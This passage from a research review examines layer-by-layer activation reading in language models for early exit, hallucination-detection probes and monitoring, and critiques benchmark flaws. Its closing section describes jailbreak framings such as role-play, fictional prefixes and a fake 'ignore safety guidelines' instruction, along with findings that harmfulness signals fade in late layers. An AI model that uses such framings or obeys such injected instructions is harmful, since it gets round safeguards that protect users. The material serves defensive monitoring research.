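Early exit can skip far fewer layers in newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, stopped processing each token once a layer's scores for the whole vocabulary were close enough to the final layer's. A real system wouldn't know the final scores in advance, so this test favours early exit. They looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points.

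| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K (grade-school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

These savings are much smaller than the quarter saved in the Python example, partly because the rule is stricter than matching the top token. The rule also uses the logit lens, which can miss an answer that a layer already contains. The trend within the Llama family is still clear. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning makes the scores match later, and that in Pythia-12B a long stretch of middle layers became less like the final layer as training went on.

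This is a bigger problem for monitors that use logit-lens curves than for those that use probes. Probes can detect hallucinations very well from middle layers that look nothing like the final output, as the single-layer results showed.

Multiple-choice questions are a sharper test of whether predictions improve steadily across layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models and ranked only the answer letters at each layer. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing and then jumped at one layer. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and finished at 86%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 and then climbed more slowly to 80%.

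Some layer must have the largest jump, so finding one is not informative by itself. The size of the jump in an average over 100 questions counts against steady refinement, because the average would rise smoothly if the jump came at a different layer for each question. The jump also stayed at the same layer across datasets, with small exceptions, and after fine-tuning. It could still mark the layer where the answer becomes readable to the lens rather than the layer where the model works it out.

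Either way, settling depth would be almost the same for most of these questions, whether or not the model answered correctly. The answer the model settled on, or how firmly it settled, would be more useful for monitoring than the layer at which it settled.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues tested directly how much layers depend on one another. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and recorded every update. Then they ran the same text with one layer skipped and measured how much each later layer's update changed:

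change(l) = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where u(l) is the ordinary update at layer l and ū(l) is the update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a good deal, while skipping one in the second half barely changed them. Yet the late layers mattered as much as the early ones to the token the model was about to produce. They make separate adjustments to that token's probabilities and do not build on one another's results.

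In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect only on later tokens. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. This suggests that the model has computed most of what it passes on to later tokens by the middle layers.

At about the same depth, updates also become smaller relative to the residual stream, and their direction changes. For much of the first half of the network they tend to point against the stream, which suggests erasure, while in the second half they point along it and strengthen what is there. The logit lens's predictions also begin to resemble the final prediction at about this depth.

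Iterative inference therefore describes the second half of the model fairly well, but not the first. A probe for detecting whether an answer as a whole is going wrong should start near the middle, where the model holds information that later tokens will use. That fits the hallucination probes that did best at layers 12 to 18, though not the self-harm probes that did best near the end. A trajectory detector also has to allow for the change at mid-depth, which occurs on ordinary text. Comparing each layer with the same layer on normal answers would be safer than looking for any large or sudden change.

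In the same study, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and the best matches were at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. An operator who upgrades within a model family should therefore probably start looking for a good layer at the same fraction of the depth.

### Whether harder questions use more depth

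If models used more layers for harder questions, trajectory features would partly measure difficulty. Csordás and colleagues summarized the depth used by a problem as a weighted average of layer numbers,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. They used only 20 examples at each level, so a small effect could have escaped them.

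In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached the same conclusion with Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their tasks ranged from everyday common sense to the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Versions trained for long written reasoning used no more depth per token than the originals.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are shaky. For Qwen2.5-14B on the common-sense task, the "effective depth" was 58% of the model when they defined it by the direction of updates, 85% by the distance from the final prediction, and 96% by overlap among the top five tokens. For one small reasoning model, the distance measure put the effective depth at layer 20 on common sense, layer 1 on grade-school maths and layer 24 on the AIME.

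A more controlled experiment produced results that partly conflict with Csordás and Hu's. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. Every answer was one token, and the researchers varied the difficulty by changing the number of relationships the model had to combine, from 2 to 10. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the easy stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on the hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Csordás and Hu averaged over all the tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy to predict even when the question is hard, so they could have missed an effect confined to the decisive token.

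In that case a detector could look useful without detecting failure. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. A feature that identifies hard questions perfectly, but carries no further information about which answers are wrong, would score an AUROC of 0.74. Within either group alone, it would score 0.5. A fair test of a trajectory feature therefore compares right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, as Jiang and colleagues did when they reworded the same fact.

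Curth and colleagues also found that the last few layers often spread probability out again after it had concentrated on family words. On the 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its top prediction was often a fill-in-the-blank line. They suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model. A monitor that treated every late reversal as a lost answer would count such formatting effects as failures.

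### Whether early guesses are the model's or the lens's

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes depth as "guess-then-refine". The researchers applied the tuned lens to four models predicting the next word of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of those early guesses changed by the last layer. Function words such as "the" first became the top guess at about layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20.

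The early guesses may owe more to the lens than to the model. The training of a tuned lens minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distributions p and the lens output q. Suppose a layer contained no information about the next token, so that the lens had to give the same q for every text. If p̄ is the average of the final distributions, then

average KL(p, q) = average KL(p, p̄) + KL(p̄, q)

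Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p̄. The best output is therefore the overall frequency of each token, with words like "the" at the top. A lens would produce frequent words from a layer that carries no information about the next token, even if the model had not yet formed a prediction.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on this problem. They first showed that the average probability the lens gives each token in early layers matches the average at the final layer, but the formula also predicts this match for an empty layer. They then retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on its training cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained among the most common early guesses. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model is guessing "the" or the layer contains little information about the next word. With the logit lens,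 common tokens are a minority of the early guesses.

The evidence for a change of stage around the middle layers is better because one test doesn't use a lens. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state at one layer from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after an insertion at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one at a later layer. By that later layer, the model had evidently established which kind of answer to give, and the layers after that chose among the options.

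Replacements in the first few layers occur on nearly all text, so a monitor can ignore most of them. A replacement deserves more attention if it swaps one plausible answer for another after the model has narrowed the options.

Even there, the layer at which an answer appears can be misleading. When the models recalled a three-token fact correctly, the first token appeared around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B and the third around layer 12. Multi-token answers took more layers than single-token ones only when the recalled fact was correct. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, which agrees with the tuned-lens curves of Jiang and colleagues.

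### When late layers overturn a better answer

The trajectory does show one well-documented failure, a loss of accuracy in the late layers when the prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, which Belrose and colleagues also found. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied it with the logit lens, using up to 40 examples with consistently swapped labels, so that a beet might be labelled a "sport". Accuracy rose similarly through the early layers whether the examples were right or wrong, then diverged at a "critical layer", which for GPT-J came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. After that point, accuracy fell if the examples were wrong.

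To find the cause, they switched off parts of the later layers. The figures are average accuracies for GPT-J over 14 datasets.

| What they switched off after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention heads caused this, apparently by copying labels from the earlier examples. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

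In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and used it to build a safeguard. The model answers from the first layer whose highest probability reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the system answers the question without the supplied context. On most of their classification datasets, early exit beat the full model on misleading examples over a wide range of thresholds. At some thresholds, it also kept nearly all the benefit of good examples.

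Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold by comparing the error with and without the context on labelled questions. Because the question is the same in both cases, its difficulty largely cancels out. This is a better design for a monitor than a raw measure of late change, but the threshold depends on having calibration data that resemble the bad context the model will receive.

Both studies also rely on a particular meaning of "wrong". A user may want unusual labels, in which case a model that adopts them in late layers is following instructions. The trajectory shows that the context overrode the model's earlier prediction, which is a failure only if the model should have kept that prediction.

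(The word "overthinking" has a second meaning in research on written reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. That is a pattern over the token sequence and implies nothing about layers.)

### Repeated and looped layers

Lastly, iterative inference predicts that extra passes through the same layers will improve the answer. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested this without retraining the models. Simply repeating a block of layers in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, for every block tested, sometimes to near chance. The extra passes seem to push the hidden states outside the range the layers received in training.

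Averaging the repeated states with the original one removed most of the damage. With this change, looping a block around the middle of the model raised the score in 12 of 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was one point, on grade-school maths, and each gain was smaller than the reported uncertainty in the score. The gains in the Gemma models were consistent, which is mildly encouraging, but Llama-3-8B did worse on several tests. On this evidence, ordinary layers are at best weakly interchangeable refinement steps.

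Looped models build refinement into their design by applying one shared block of layers several times, and each token can leave the loop at a different point. In an example from *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), a model has two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers, so a token that loops r times passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 12 for two loops and 20 for four. Some models use a small trained gate to decide when a token should leave, while others stop when successive states or predictions converge. As in ordinary early exit, the system has to supply the missing states of tokens that left early, either by copying each token's last state or by keeping a single shared slot that each loop overwrites.

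Some evidence suggests that this design makes depth depend more on the problem. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was stronger in a model with shared layers.

A fixed layer number does not identify a comparable state for every token in such a model. A single-layer probe could instead read each token's state as it leaves the loop. Trajectory measures need more care because arc length summed over the loops would grow with the number of loops, and so would largely duplicate the exit rule's estimate of difficulty. Dividing by the number of loops, or comparing only tokens that looped equally often, would reduce this problem.

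*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a recurrent model that can pass each token through the whole stack several times. The number of passes is an external setting, although a trained probe can also choose when to stop. If the number is fixed, every token's trajectory has the same length, so the length carries no information about difficulty. A monitor could instead test whether answers are more often wrong when the states are still changing on the last pass.

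## Hallucination: what remains after benchmark flaws are removed

Ordinary models only partly refine their answers from layer to layer, so we can't determine from theory how many layers a monitor should read. Researchers have most often compared the options on hallucination. The best evidence for reading every layer comes from two detectors from 2025. Their developers tested both on answers that the models wrote themselves, which Damirchi and colleagues did not do.

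### CLAP: attention across the layers

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAP, a probe that reads the hidden states of all layers at the end of the answer. It processes the layers as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

1. A learned matrix shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers.
2. The probe lines up the shortened states in layer order and puts one extra learned vector in front of them.
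3. One or two small transformer layers let the extra vector collect information from the others through attention.
4. A linear classifier turns the extra vector into a probability of hallucination.

A concatenation probe weights each layer the same way for every answer. CLAP uses attention, which lets the weights depend on the answer, so it could in principle rely on layer 12 for one answer and layer 20 for another.

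Suresh and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall, and on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Averaged over the datasets, CLAP had a higher AUROC than a linear probe on the last layer in all five models, but only by 0.001 to 0.025. The last layer is also a weak baseline. In Lee and colleagues' study, a last-layer probe scored 0.034 below one on the best layer, a larger gap than CLAP's gain in any model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newest of the five, the entropy of the model's output did better than CLAP (0.697 against 0.681) and can be computed without access to the activations.

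The transfer test has a stronger baseline. For each of 20 pairs of datasets, Suresh and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on one dataset, kept the probe that did best on that dataset's validation data, and tested it on the other dataset. CLAP's AUROC was 1.3 to 3.6% higher than this probe's in four models and 1.6% lower in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CLAP also beat a majority vote among the probes at all layers in every model, by 1.3 to 5.9%. But a majority vote ignores each probe's confidence, so it is a cruder combination than the averages in LayerMix and HalluTracer.

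It is doubtful that attention contributed anything. On Llama-7B, a simpler probe shrank the hidden states in the same way, joined them into one vector and fitted a linear classifier. It scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, while the better version of CLAP scored 0.820 and 0.866. The developers argue that attention helps when probes are transferred to a different kind of question. On questions about which country a city is in, CLAP scored 0.574 after training on TriviaQA and 0.558 after training on Natural Questions, while the best of the simpler probes scored 0.575 and 0.544. These scores are all too close to chance for an operator to rely on the differences between them.

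A modest detector can still be useful if the system can improve flagged answers. In one experiment, the system regenerated an answer with a different decoding method whenever CLAP flagged it. Over six combinations of model and dataset, the share of correct answers rose from 42.1% to 53.8%. Using the other decoding method on every question gave 49.1%, because it also made some correct answers wrong.

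### ACT-ViT: the grid as an image

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Token Probes* that the best place to read a model's activations varies from model to model. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last three tokens of the answer. On a dataset about film roles, the best position in Mistral-7B was the first answer token at layer 14. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes at that position scored about seven points below those at each model's best position.

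The detector, ACT-ViT, therefore reads the whole grid and treats each cell as a pixel, with several thousand channels instead of a colour image's three. It first shrinks the grid to 8 rows and 100 columns by keeping each channel's largest value within each region. A linear map, fitted separately for each language model, then converts the cells to a common size. Finally, a vision transformer cuts the grid into patches and applies attention across them. ACT-ViT covers all the model's layers, but shrinking the grid discards the order of layers within each region, and the detector never subtracts one layer from another.

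Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on three models and five datasets. In each of the 15 combinations, the best earlier detector was a probe on one layer and one token. ACT-ViT's AUROC was on average 0.028 higher than the best probe's, ranging from 0.006 lower to 0.071 higher. This version of ACT-ViT was trained on all 15 training sets at once, whereas each probe was trained on one. When ACT-ViT was also trained on one set at a time, its average lead was 0.017, and it scored lower than the best probe in four of the 15 combinations.

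That is still a real improvement, but it can't be attributed to reading more layers alone, because ACT-ViT also reads many tokens, while the probe reads one token at one layer. More input doesn't by itself improve a detector. When the researchers gave the same shrunken grid to an ordinary neural network, it scored below the selected single-position probe in 14 of 15 combinations. With 4,096 numbers per cell, the grid holds about 3.3 million numbers per answer, which gives such a network many ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

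The transfer results are harder to judge. ACT-ViT was trained on 14 of the 15 combinations and scored answers from the one left out. It beat the best measure based on output probabilities in 13 cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out single-layer probes because they said these can't handle an unseen dataset, but the tests of CLAP trained such probes on some datasets and applied them to another. The left-out dataset also wasn't entirely unseen, since the training data included the other two models' answers to it.

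ACT-ViT's results were more convincing when it was transferred to a new language model. With the vision transformer frozen and only a new linear map trained on labelled answers from the new model, it beat the best probes in 13 of 15 combinations. What the detector had learned from other models evidently carried over. Pretraining also reduced the number of labels needed. On one combination, a pretrained ACT-ViT given about 1,000 examples beat a probe trained on 10,000.

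### Prepared answers and the model's own answers

In a teacher-forced benchmark, researchers feed the model a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" twice, once followed by "Canberra", which they label correct, and once followed by "Sydney", which they label a hallucination. They record the activations while the model reads each text. In a live-generation benchmark, the model gets only the question and writes an answer, which a person or another model then labels.

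If the model knows that Australia's capital is Canberra, it answers correctly, and the live benchmark records no hallucination. The teacher-forced benchmark still contains one, because it supplies a wrong answer that the model would not have written. In Lee and colleagues' pilot, a direction learned from prepared answers failed on a model's own answers, which suggests how much this difference can matter.

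Prepared answers also reflect the style of whoever wrote them. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. If these tend to be longer than the true ones or to repeat the question, a probe can separate them without any information about truth. A high AUROC won't reveal this, but a control that uses only the text can.

### The PARALLAX study

Hussain and Kantarcioglu built *PARALLAX* (May 2026) around such a control. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and the main ones on 11 other models. The 12 models come from six families and have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Of the six datasets, they classify HaluEval, MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as live. RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, and HaluBench covers questions from several fields.

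Their control converts each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and compares the lists:

control score = cos(words of the hallucinated answer, words of the reference answer)

The other three detectors in the table below are logistic regressions on hidden states, and they matter most for the choice between one layer and several. The difference probe is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method. They call it DRIFT, but an unrelated detector from January 2026 has the same name, so "difference probe" is safer. It works as follows:

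1. Take the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 in Llama-3.3-70B.
2. Average each layer's states over the tokens of the answer.
3. For each of the six pairs of layers, subtract the lower state from the upper one, and add the cosine between the two states and the length of the difference.
4. Join everything into one vector, which has 49,164 numbers for this model, and fit the regression.

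The concatenation probe joins the averaged states at 60%, 70% and 80% of the depth without subtracting. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reads the last token at one layer, selected in this version by cross-validation. The figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Dataset | Text-only control | Difference probe, four layers | Concatenation probe, three layers | SAPLMA, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
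| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, the control outperforms both multi-layer probes without using any activations. When the test was repeated with answers that the model wrote itself, the difference probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. SAPLMA's low score on HaluEval is also consistent with the multi-layer probes relying on the wording of the answers, since they average over every token of the answer while SAPLMA reads only the last one.

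The control uses the reference answer, which a monitor would not have. Its formula also produces one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the true and false answers get separate scores. If the control compares each answer with the reference, a true answer is compared with itself, and the control can hardly fail to tell true from false. The case against HaluEval doesn't depend on this control, because the word-only classifier in *Reasoning Errors* did nearly as well without a reference answer.

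### The comparison over twelve models

The most useful part of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study compares these three probes on all 12 models, using the same datasets and relative depths. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Detector | Layers read | Tokens read | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference probe | Four, at 60–85% of depth | Average over the answer | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| Concatenation probe | Three, at 60–80% of depth | Average over the answer | 0.883 | 0.718 |
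| SAPLMA | One | Last | 0.879 | 0.706 |

On HaluBench the three are indistinguishable. For Llama-3.3-70B, the 95% confidence interval for the difference probe runs from 0.889 to 0.938, which is more than ten times as wide as the gap between any two of the averages. The differences are clearer on TruthfulQA, where the concatenation probe beat the difference probe in all 12 models and SAPLMA beat it in 11. These 12 results aren't independent, because the same questions were used for every model, but they make an advantage from subtraction unlikely on this dataset.

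The difference probe performed worse than the concatenation probe, even though the comparison favoured it. It uses an extra layer, and its cosines and lengths are nonlinear features that a concatenation probe can't reproduce. The most likely reason for the worse performance is that subtraction discards useful information.

The comparison with SAPLMA is weaker evidence because SAPLMA differs from the other methods in tokens as well as layers. An ablation on Llama-3.3-70B better isolates the effect of adding layers. The best single layer scored 0.898 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA, while the four-layer difference probe scored 0.915 and 0.729. Using several layers therefore added one or two points in this ablation. Plain concatenation achieved most of that gain on HaluBench and outscored the difference probe on TruthfulQA. Choosing a reasonable layer matters far more, since a probe at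 20% of the depth scored only 0.741 and 0.611.

None of this tests a full trajectory. The difference probe uses no layers from the lower 60% of the model, and each of its differences spans 5% to 25% of the depth, so it would miss a signal that appears and disappears between two of the chosen layers. The 12-model comparison did not include Zhang and colleagues' ICR Probe or Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM, which both read every update.

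### Problems in the study

PARALLAX, a paper about careless evaluation, contains a surprising number of inconsistencies, some of which affect its main conclusions.

The most serious problem is with the word "live", because the models seem to have read stored answers from other systems instead of writing their own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give one balance of labels for each dataset, such as 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers in HaluBench. If each of the 12 models had written its own answers, the balance would vary, since weaker models would make more mistakes. The stored answers came from normal generation, which may reduce the problem of a telltale writing style, but the activations still come from a model reading the answer, not the model that wrote it. A poor score on RAGTruth may therefore mean only that one model's activations reveal little about another model's mistakes.

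The paper presents RAGTruth as an unsolved problem, and its text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods. But its results table lists 0.78 for a probe that uses how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method. If 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is difficult but not hopeless, although this probe requires generating ten answers. If 0.78 is a mistake, other entries in the table could also be wrong.

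HaluBench also has textual shortcuts. One figure shows the text-only control at about 0.50 on the live datasets, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. The probes score well above that, at 0.91, but the control is a fixed similarity score, and a classifier trained on the words of the answers might close some of the gap. TruthfulQA has a similar problem. The difference probe scores 0.729 there and the control scores 0.69. The authors flag any result within 0.05 of the control as a possible artefact, so they should have flagged this one. Averaged over the 12 models, the difference probe scores below the control.

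The transfer table is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. The scores on its diagonal, where the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, should roughly match those in the main table, but they are lower: 0.640 against 0.96 for HaluEval, 0.804 against 0.91 for HaluBench, and 0.595 against 0.73 for TruthfulQA. The difference probe also scores 0.890 on MedHallu in another table but 0.55 in the main one. Until someone explains these gaps, the paper's finding that probes transfer badly deserves little weight.

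The comparison across 12 models is more reliable than the other results. An error in the shared data or extraction would probably have affected all three probes, so it is less likely to have changed their ranking than their scores. The comparison therefore supports a claim about which probe is best, but it is weak evidence of how well any of them would work in deployment.

### One layer on freely written answers

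The other *DRIFT*, by Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, is the best evidence against the pessimism about live answers. Three models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of professional and academic subjects. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. The detector is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of many tokens at a single intermediate layer.

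Given the question and the answer, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.854 over the 12 combinations, with a range of 0.759 to 0.940. It beat semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers, in every combination. Detectors also transferred well between datasets, mostly scoring between 0.75 and 0.93 when trained on one and tested on another, with the layer fixed at 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions, so this is an easier test than moving from trivia to medicine or law.

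These scores don't directly contradict the low ones on RAGTruth. The detector had more than 31,000 labelled answers for TriviaQA alone, compared with 500 for RAGTruth, and it read the activations of the model that wrote the answers. The task was also different, and a model may represent its own uncertainty when it lacks a fact but not when it misreports a document. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their method can't detect errors of logic or false beliefs that the model acquired in training.

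The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the best-performing layer for each combination and don't report choosing it on separate data. A larger concern is that a second version of the detector, which reads only the question, averaged 0.810. Most of the performance is therefore available before the model starts answering, which suggests that the detector mainly recognises questions the model is likely to get wrong. An operator could use it to send such questions to a stronger model, but it's much less useful for finding a false sentence in a long answer.

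*DRIFT* shows that a monitor can perform well on live answers without using an activation trajectory. It includes no multi-layer detector, so we can't tell from it whether more layers would have helped.

### Separating bad answers from hard questions

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested whether detectors do more than recognise hard questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each question. They then calculated a within-question AUROC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. A detector that only recognised hard questions would score 0.5.

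Sampling several answers creates a new way to go wrong. If researchers divide the answers at random, with 75% for training and 25% for testing, the probability that a question ends up on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

The detector can then learn which questions the model usually gets wrong and recognise them in the test set. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector, LOTUS, and on an earlier one that reads the last layer. Splitting the data by answer instead of by question raised the two detectors' AUROCs by 0.024 to 0.133, which is larger than nearly every difference between detectors in this field. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe collecting one answer per question from each model, so their single-dataset comparison probably avoided the problem.

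When no question appeared in both the training and test sets, ACT-ViT scored between 0.791 and 0.928 across two models and four datasets. Its within-question AUROC, reported for two of the datasets, ranged from 0.785 to 0.835. ACT-ViT therefore detects something about the particular answer, and the positive result from 2025 holds under a stricter test, though it is weaker.

LOTUS averaged 0.861, slightly better than ACT-ViT's 0.849, although it reads only nine consecutive layers in the middle and upper part of the model. Reading every layer evidently brought no advantage over reading a well-placed band of layers. Sharma and colleagues ran ACT-ViT on 20 token positions instead of its usual 100 because their answers were short.

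### What several layers add on live answers

LOTUS also provides a cleaner test of subtraction than PARALLAX, because it uses true updates between successive layers. It finds a high and a low percentile, over the tokens of the answer, for each number in the hidden state and each number in the update. When Sharma and colleagues gave the detector only the hidden-state percentiles, its AUROC averaged 0.001 lower than the full method's. With only the update percentiles, it averaged 0.011 lower. Updates did slightly better than hidden states on TruthfulQA in both models and worse on the other three datasets. The updates therefore contain nearly all the signal, but there is no sign that they contain more than the hidden states.

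Two further experiments show that a detector loses information if it merges the layers too early. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained five detectors on all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B as it answered reading-comprehension questions. A network that averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens scored 0.744. One that averaged over tokens but processed each layer separately scored 0.807. Three transformer designs scored 0.829 to 0.858, but they also kept the tokens separate, so their additional gain may be unrelated to layers. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) measured how much attention changes between successive layers in models that describe images. The full list of changes gave an AUROC of 0.880, and replacing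 it with its mean, maximum and standard deviation lowered the AUROC by 0.074.

Neither experiment included a single-layer probe, the baseline an operator needs for comparison. Averaging hidden states across all layers is a poor substitute because it mixes layers that detect hallucination well with layers that don't.

Sharma and colleagues tested single layers on Qwen2.5-7B. The best one scored 0.890 on TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and 0.879 on TruthfulQA. The nine-layer method scored 0.879 and 0.878. These results don't prove that one layer is better, because the single-layer tests used a different classifier and a different division of the data, and the best layer was picked after seeing the results. In a more closely matched comparison, with the same number of features, the best single layer and a plain average of the nine layers both scored close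 to the full method.

Live benchmarks need a text-only control as much as teacher-forced ones do. In the same set of single-layer scores, a probe on a summary of the answer's embeddings, which contain nothing from the question or the surrounding words, scored 0.773 on TyDiQA and 0.823 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the vocabulary and length of the answer were enough to get within 0.06 of the best layer, even though the model had written every answer itself. Letting the model write removes the outside author, but the model may also word its wrong answers differently from its right ones. A probe can exploit that difference, which may disappear when users ask about something else.

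## Jailbreaks: how harmfulness signals rise and fade across layers

A monitor may be able to detect a jailbreak before the model generates any output, because the harmful request is usually still in the prompt, presented as role-play or fiction or placed inside a fake system message. If the model complies, either it never represented the request as harmful, or it did and its later layers produced a compliant answer anyway. In the second case, the choice of layer would matter more than it does for hallucination. A probe near the output could miss an attack that a probe in the middle layers would catch, and the drop in the harmfulness signal between them would itself be a warning sign.

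### Recognition followed by override

Liu, He and colleagues call this second possibility the "recognition–enforcement gap" in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained a small nonlinear probe on the last prompt token at every layer of several open models, then added wrappers to harmful prompts, some as simple as a sentence saying the content was fictional. Role-play and similar framings cut the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. In Qwen3-4B, probes in the early layers detected harmful prompts with a "fictional" prefix, while probes in the final layers largely missed them.

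*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from comparing jailbreaks with known harmful and benign prompts. For one type of attack, the jailbreaks' hidden states were closest to those of harmful prompts around layers 16 to 20, then drifted towards those of benign prompts after about layer 22. The hypothesis is plausible because Halawi and colleagues showed, using wrongly labelled examples, that late layers can overturn an earlier prediction.

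Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported a rise and fall in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the blog post *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base question, a harmful variant, and a paraphrase of the base. The score at each of the 80 layers was

score(l) = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

where the distance is one minus the cosine between two hidden states. For ordinary harmful requests, the score rose through nearly the whole model and lost only 6–13% between its peak and the last layer. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then lost 51%.

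The jailbreak result is weak evidence of override because of how the prompts were built. In the published example, the base question is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant puts a fake instruction to ignore safety guidelines before the same question. Both prompts make the same request, so the score measures the effect of the fake instruction. A fall in the score in late layers means that the instruction matters less near the output, as one would expect if the model refused both prompts.

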